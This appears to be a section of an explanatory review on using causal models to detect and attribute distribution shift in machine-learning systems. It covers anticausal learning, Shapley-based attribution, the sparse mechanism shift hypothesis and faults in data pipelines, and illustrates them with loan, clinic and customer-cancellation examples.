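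### Inputs as causes and inputs as effects

The direction of cause and effect influences how likely a change in the input–output relationship is to show up in the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In causal prediction, the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it. In anticausal prediction, the outcome causes the inputs. When a program reads a handwritten 7, the outcome it predicts is the writer's intention to write a 7, which caused the image.

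Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and vice versa. A change in the mechanism is therefore no reason to expect the distribution of the cause to change too.

For causal prediction, this is bad news for input-novelty detectors. P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so a change in P(Y|X) gives no reason to expect a change in the inputs. For anticausal prediction, the two mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and the distribution of the inputs depends on both:

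P(X) = sum over y of P(X|y) · P(y)

Perry and colleagues prove that if either of these mechanisms changes, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. The clinic's rise in flu from 5% to 30% of patients is an example. The proof assumes that changes never cancel out exactly. If flu rose to 30% but a milder strain gave only about 22% of flu patients a fever, the share of patients with a fever would stay at 13.5%, and the change would not be visible in the intake forms.

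Even when the inputs change, the change may not show which mechanism caused it. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch "some rough ideas" for finding out. Suppose a sensor reading is the sum of a cause with two possible values and random noise, so the distribution of readings has two humps. If one hump grows and the other shrinks, one value has become more common and the other less so. If the humps get wider, the noise has increased. This works only because the operator already knows what form the mechanism takes.

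### Evidence and objections

Schölkopf and colleagues checked a related prediction against published experiments. If P(X) contains information about P(Y|X) only in anticausal tasks, extra unlabelled inputs should help a learner in those tasks and not in causal ones. In a comparison of regression methods, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest two-sided value the test can give for seven datasets) but made little difference on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing.

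This evidence is suggestive but weak. The samples are small, and the researchers relied on their own judgement about which datasets were causal. The experiments also measured what can be learned from inputs about a fixed relationship, not whether inputs change when the relationship does.

One objection to the independence assumption is that researchers do not agree on what it means. According to *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), one definition requires the cause to be uncorrelated with the slope of the function that links it to the effect. Another requires that a description of the cause's distribution not help shorten a description of the mechanism.

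This assumption is also more plausible in nature than in society. Schölkopf and colleagues defend it for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it", but loan applicants respond to their circumstances. When an employer closes, people can become less able to repay and more likely to apply. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that both factors can change when two datasets differ in a common cause of the inputs and the outcome, or when someone has selected the data according to a common effect of the two.

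Finally, the causal direction is often debatable. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) treats images of tissue as the cause of their labels, because pathologists look at an image before deciding whether it shows a tumour. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) treats a skin condition as the cause of its photograph. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to opposite expectations about whether unlabelled images will reveal a change in the input–output relationship.

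### Attributing a change to mechanisms

When several mechanisms change, an operator may want to know how much each one matters. In the earlier example, the employer closes, the share of type A applicants rises to 70%, and the lender's error rate rises by 28 points. The new mix of applicants would have left the error rate at 10% without the closure, but it adds 8 points after the closure. The new mix's contribution therefore depends on which change the lender considers first.

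Budhathoki and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They replace the old mechanisms with the new ones in every possible order and average each mechanism's contribution. For the lender, the change in the mix contributes (0 + 8)/2 = 4 points and the change in employment contributes (20 + 28)/2 = 24. Cai and colleagues' decomposition, which needs no causal graph, also attributed about 24 points to a changed relationship, but it cannot show that they came from employment.

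Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to explain the difference in income between men and women. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. The method attributed almost the whole difference to the mechanism for occupation given education. But the graph left out most of the other attributes in the dataset. If men and women with the same education differ in an omitted attribute that affects occupation, the method will attribute that effect to the occupation mechanism.

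Zhang and colleagues adapted the approach to explain changes in a model's performance. They reweight old cases to estimate how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed. In one test, they trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States would die, deliberately leaving many older patients out of the training data. When they applied the model to patients in the South, its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.037, and the method attributed 30% of the rise to age. Adding more older patients to the training data then reduced the performance gap between the regions by 37%.

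A test on artificial face images measured accuracy more directly. The researchers altered between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often people of each sex wear lipstick, and used the method to identify the altered ones. It was right about 90% of the time overall. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers supplied the number of altered mechanisms, and a random choice of six out of nine would be right 67% of the time. But when they altered only one mechanism, the method always found it, while a random choice would find it 11% of the time.

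### How many mechanisms change at once

Mechanism tests are most useful if only a few mechanisms change at a time, an assumption called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Perry and colleagues' formal version requires only that at least one mechanism changes between two datasets and at least one does not, so a change in ten of eleven mechanisms would count as sparse.

If the hypothesis holds, changes can help reveal the causal graph. When flu becomes more common at the clinic, only one mechanism changes in a graph with an arrow from flu to fever, the frequency of flu, whereas two change if the arrow is reversed, the frequency of fever and the probability of flu given fever. Perry and colleagues therefore count how many mechanisms change under each candidate graph and choose the graph with the fewest. They prove that, under their assumptions, no candidate can have fewer changes than the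 true graph.

Perry and colleagues tried this on measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions, and most of the arrows matched the accepted network. This gives some support to the hypothesis that changes are sparse, but a laboratory experiment usually targets particular proteins, so the result does not show that changes in the outside world are sparse too. They say that sparsity is hard to verify and call it a hypothesis, "not a fact".

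Schrouff and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. It worked about equally well for all age groups on American patients, but on 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap in accuracy between age groups grew from 1 point to 13. To find out why, they tested whether each variable depended on its direct causes in the same way in both countries. They weighted the cases so that those causes were equally common in both, then compared the variable itself. On random halves of the same data, the test's false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%.

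Their graph had three parts, and the mechanisms for all three had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older.
- Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency.
- The photographs differed even for similar patients with the same condition.

The graph was coarse, so a more detailed one might have included mechanisms that stayed the same. Still, a hospital that expected only one change would have been wrong.

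Hidden causes make changes look less sparse. If the lender recorded applicants' income and savings but not their employment, the closure could appear as simultaneous changes in the mechanisms for income, savings and repayment. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) treats variables whose mechanisms repeatedly change together as likely to share a hidden cause, but it must assume that the underlying changes are sparse and independent. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, also assumes sparsity in its model, so its results are not evidence for the hypothesis.

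### Faults in the data pipeline

Sometimes the world stays the same and only the recorded data change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Its software combines customer records with a log of listening activity. If this step fails for some customers, the software records their activity as zero.

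A software fault that records inputs incorrectly can look exactly like a concept shift. Suppose 10% of customers are inactive and 60% of them cancel, while only 5% of active customers do. If the fault records half of the active customers as inactive, the cancellation rate among customers with zero recorded activity drops from 60% to 15%, although no customer has changed their behaviour. The right response is to repair the software, and retraining could waste effort.

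Leest and colleagues estimate a model's current performance in such cases without new labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Reproduce the known fault on old, labelled data, for example by setting the activity of randomly chosen customers to zero.
2. Weight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault has not affected.
3. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the old labels.

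They tested this on 12 benchmark datasets and three collections of records spanning time. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for two of these collections. "Missing data" means some inputs became unavailable, and "changed definitions" means the software started to calculate some inputs differently.

| Assumption behind the estimate | Cancellations, missing data | Cancellations, changed definitions | Loan defaults, missing data | Loan defaults, changed definitions |
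|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 13.45 | 13.51 | 6.71 | 8.63 |
| Only the population has changed | 4.87 | 3.90 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| Only the recording has changed | 6.27 | 6.35 | 1.61 | 2.05 |
| Both have changed (Leest and colleagues) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 1.46 | 1.44 |

Allowing for both kinds of change gave the best estimates here, though the advantage was sometimes small. For the loan model's F1 score, the method did slightly worse than assuming nothing had changed. The researchers created the faults and specified in the method's input which ones had occurred. A real operator would have to discover them first, for example from a log of failed software steps. When several faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the input omitted more of them.

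The same procedure can estimate how much each repair would help. In one simulated week, the software failed to match many customers with their profiles, but fixing this would barely have improved the predictions. Fixing a less obvious error in how it classified payment methods would have helped most.

### Missing outcomes and wrong graphs

Even with a perfect causal graph, the lender still needs outcome data. It can use application forms to test the mechanisms for type and employment, but it needs repayment records to test the mechanism for repayment. If the new law changes only the repayment mechanism, no analysis of the forms can detect the change, as the equal-marginals proof shows.

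The music service may be an example. Leest and colleagues followed its model over 12 weeks, with labels that arrived after 37 days. In the eighth week, the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, and their method missed the fall. They did not establish the cause, but it was not one of the faults they had introduced. Their method assumes that customers who are alike in the variables used for weighting still behave as they used to, so it would miss any change that broke this assumption.

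An early effect of the outcome can partly make up for missing labels. Suppose 60% of borrowers who will default ask for help with payments in the first month, and 5% of other borrowers do. When defaults among type A borrowers rise from 10% to 50%, the share who ask for help rises from 10.5% to 32.5%, long before the loans end. The lender can work out the new default rate from this share if the link between default and asking for help has not also changed.

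An operator who has every label can still blame the wrong mechanism if the causal graph is wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. Suppose the multiple is one half and the average of both variables rises from 0 to 2. The change began with X if X causes Y, and with Y if Y causes X. The model's mean squared error rises by 1 in both cases, so the loss does not show where the change began. In a simulation where only P(Y|X) had changed, their method correctly assigned no blame to P(X) when they gave it the right graph. When they reversed the arrow, it divided the blame between P(Y) and P(X|Y).

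Data alone often cannot determine which causal graph is right. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that if several graphs fit the data, the contributions calculated by their method are not unique. They leave the effect of errors in the graph to future research. Experts can supply some of the arrows, but they may overlook a variable. If the music service's analysts drew a graph of customers' behaviour and left out the software that records it, they would attribute the missing activity to the customers.
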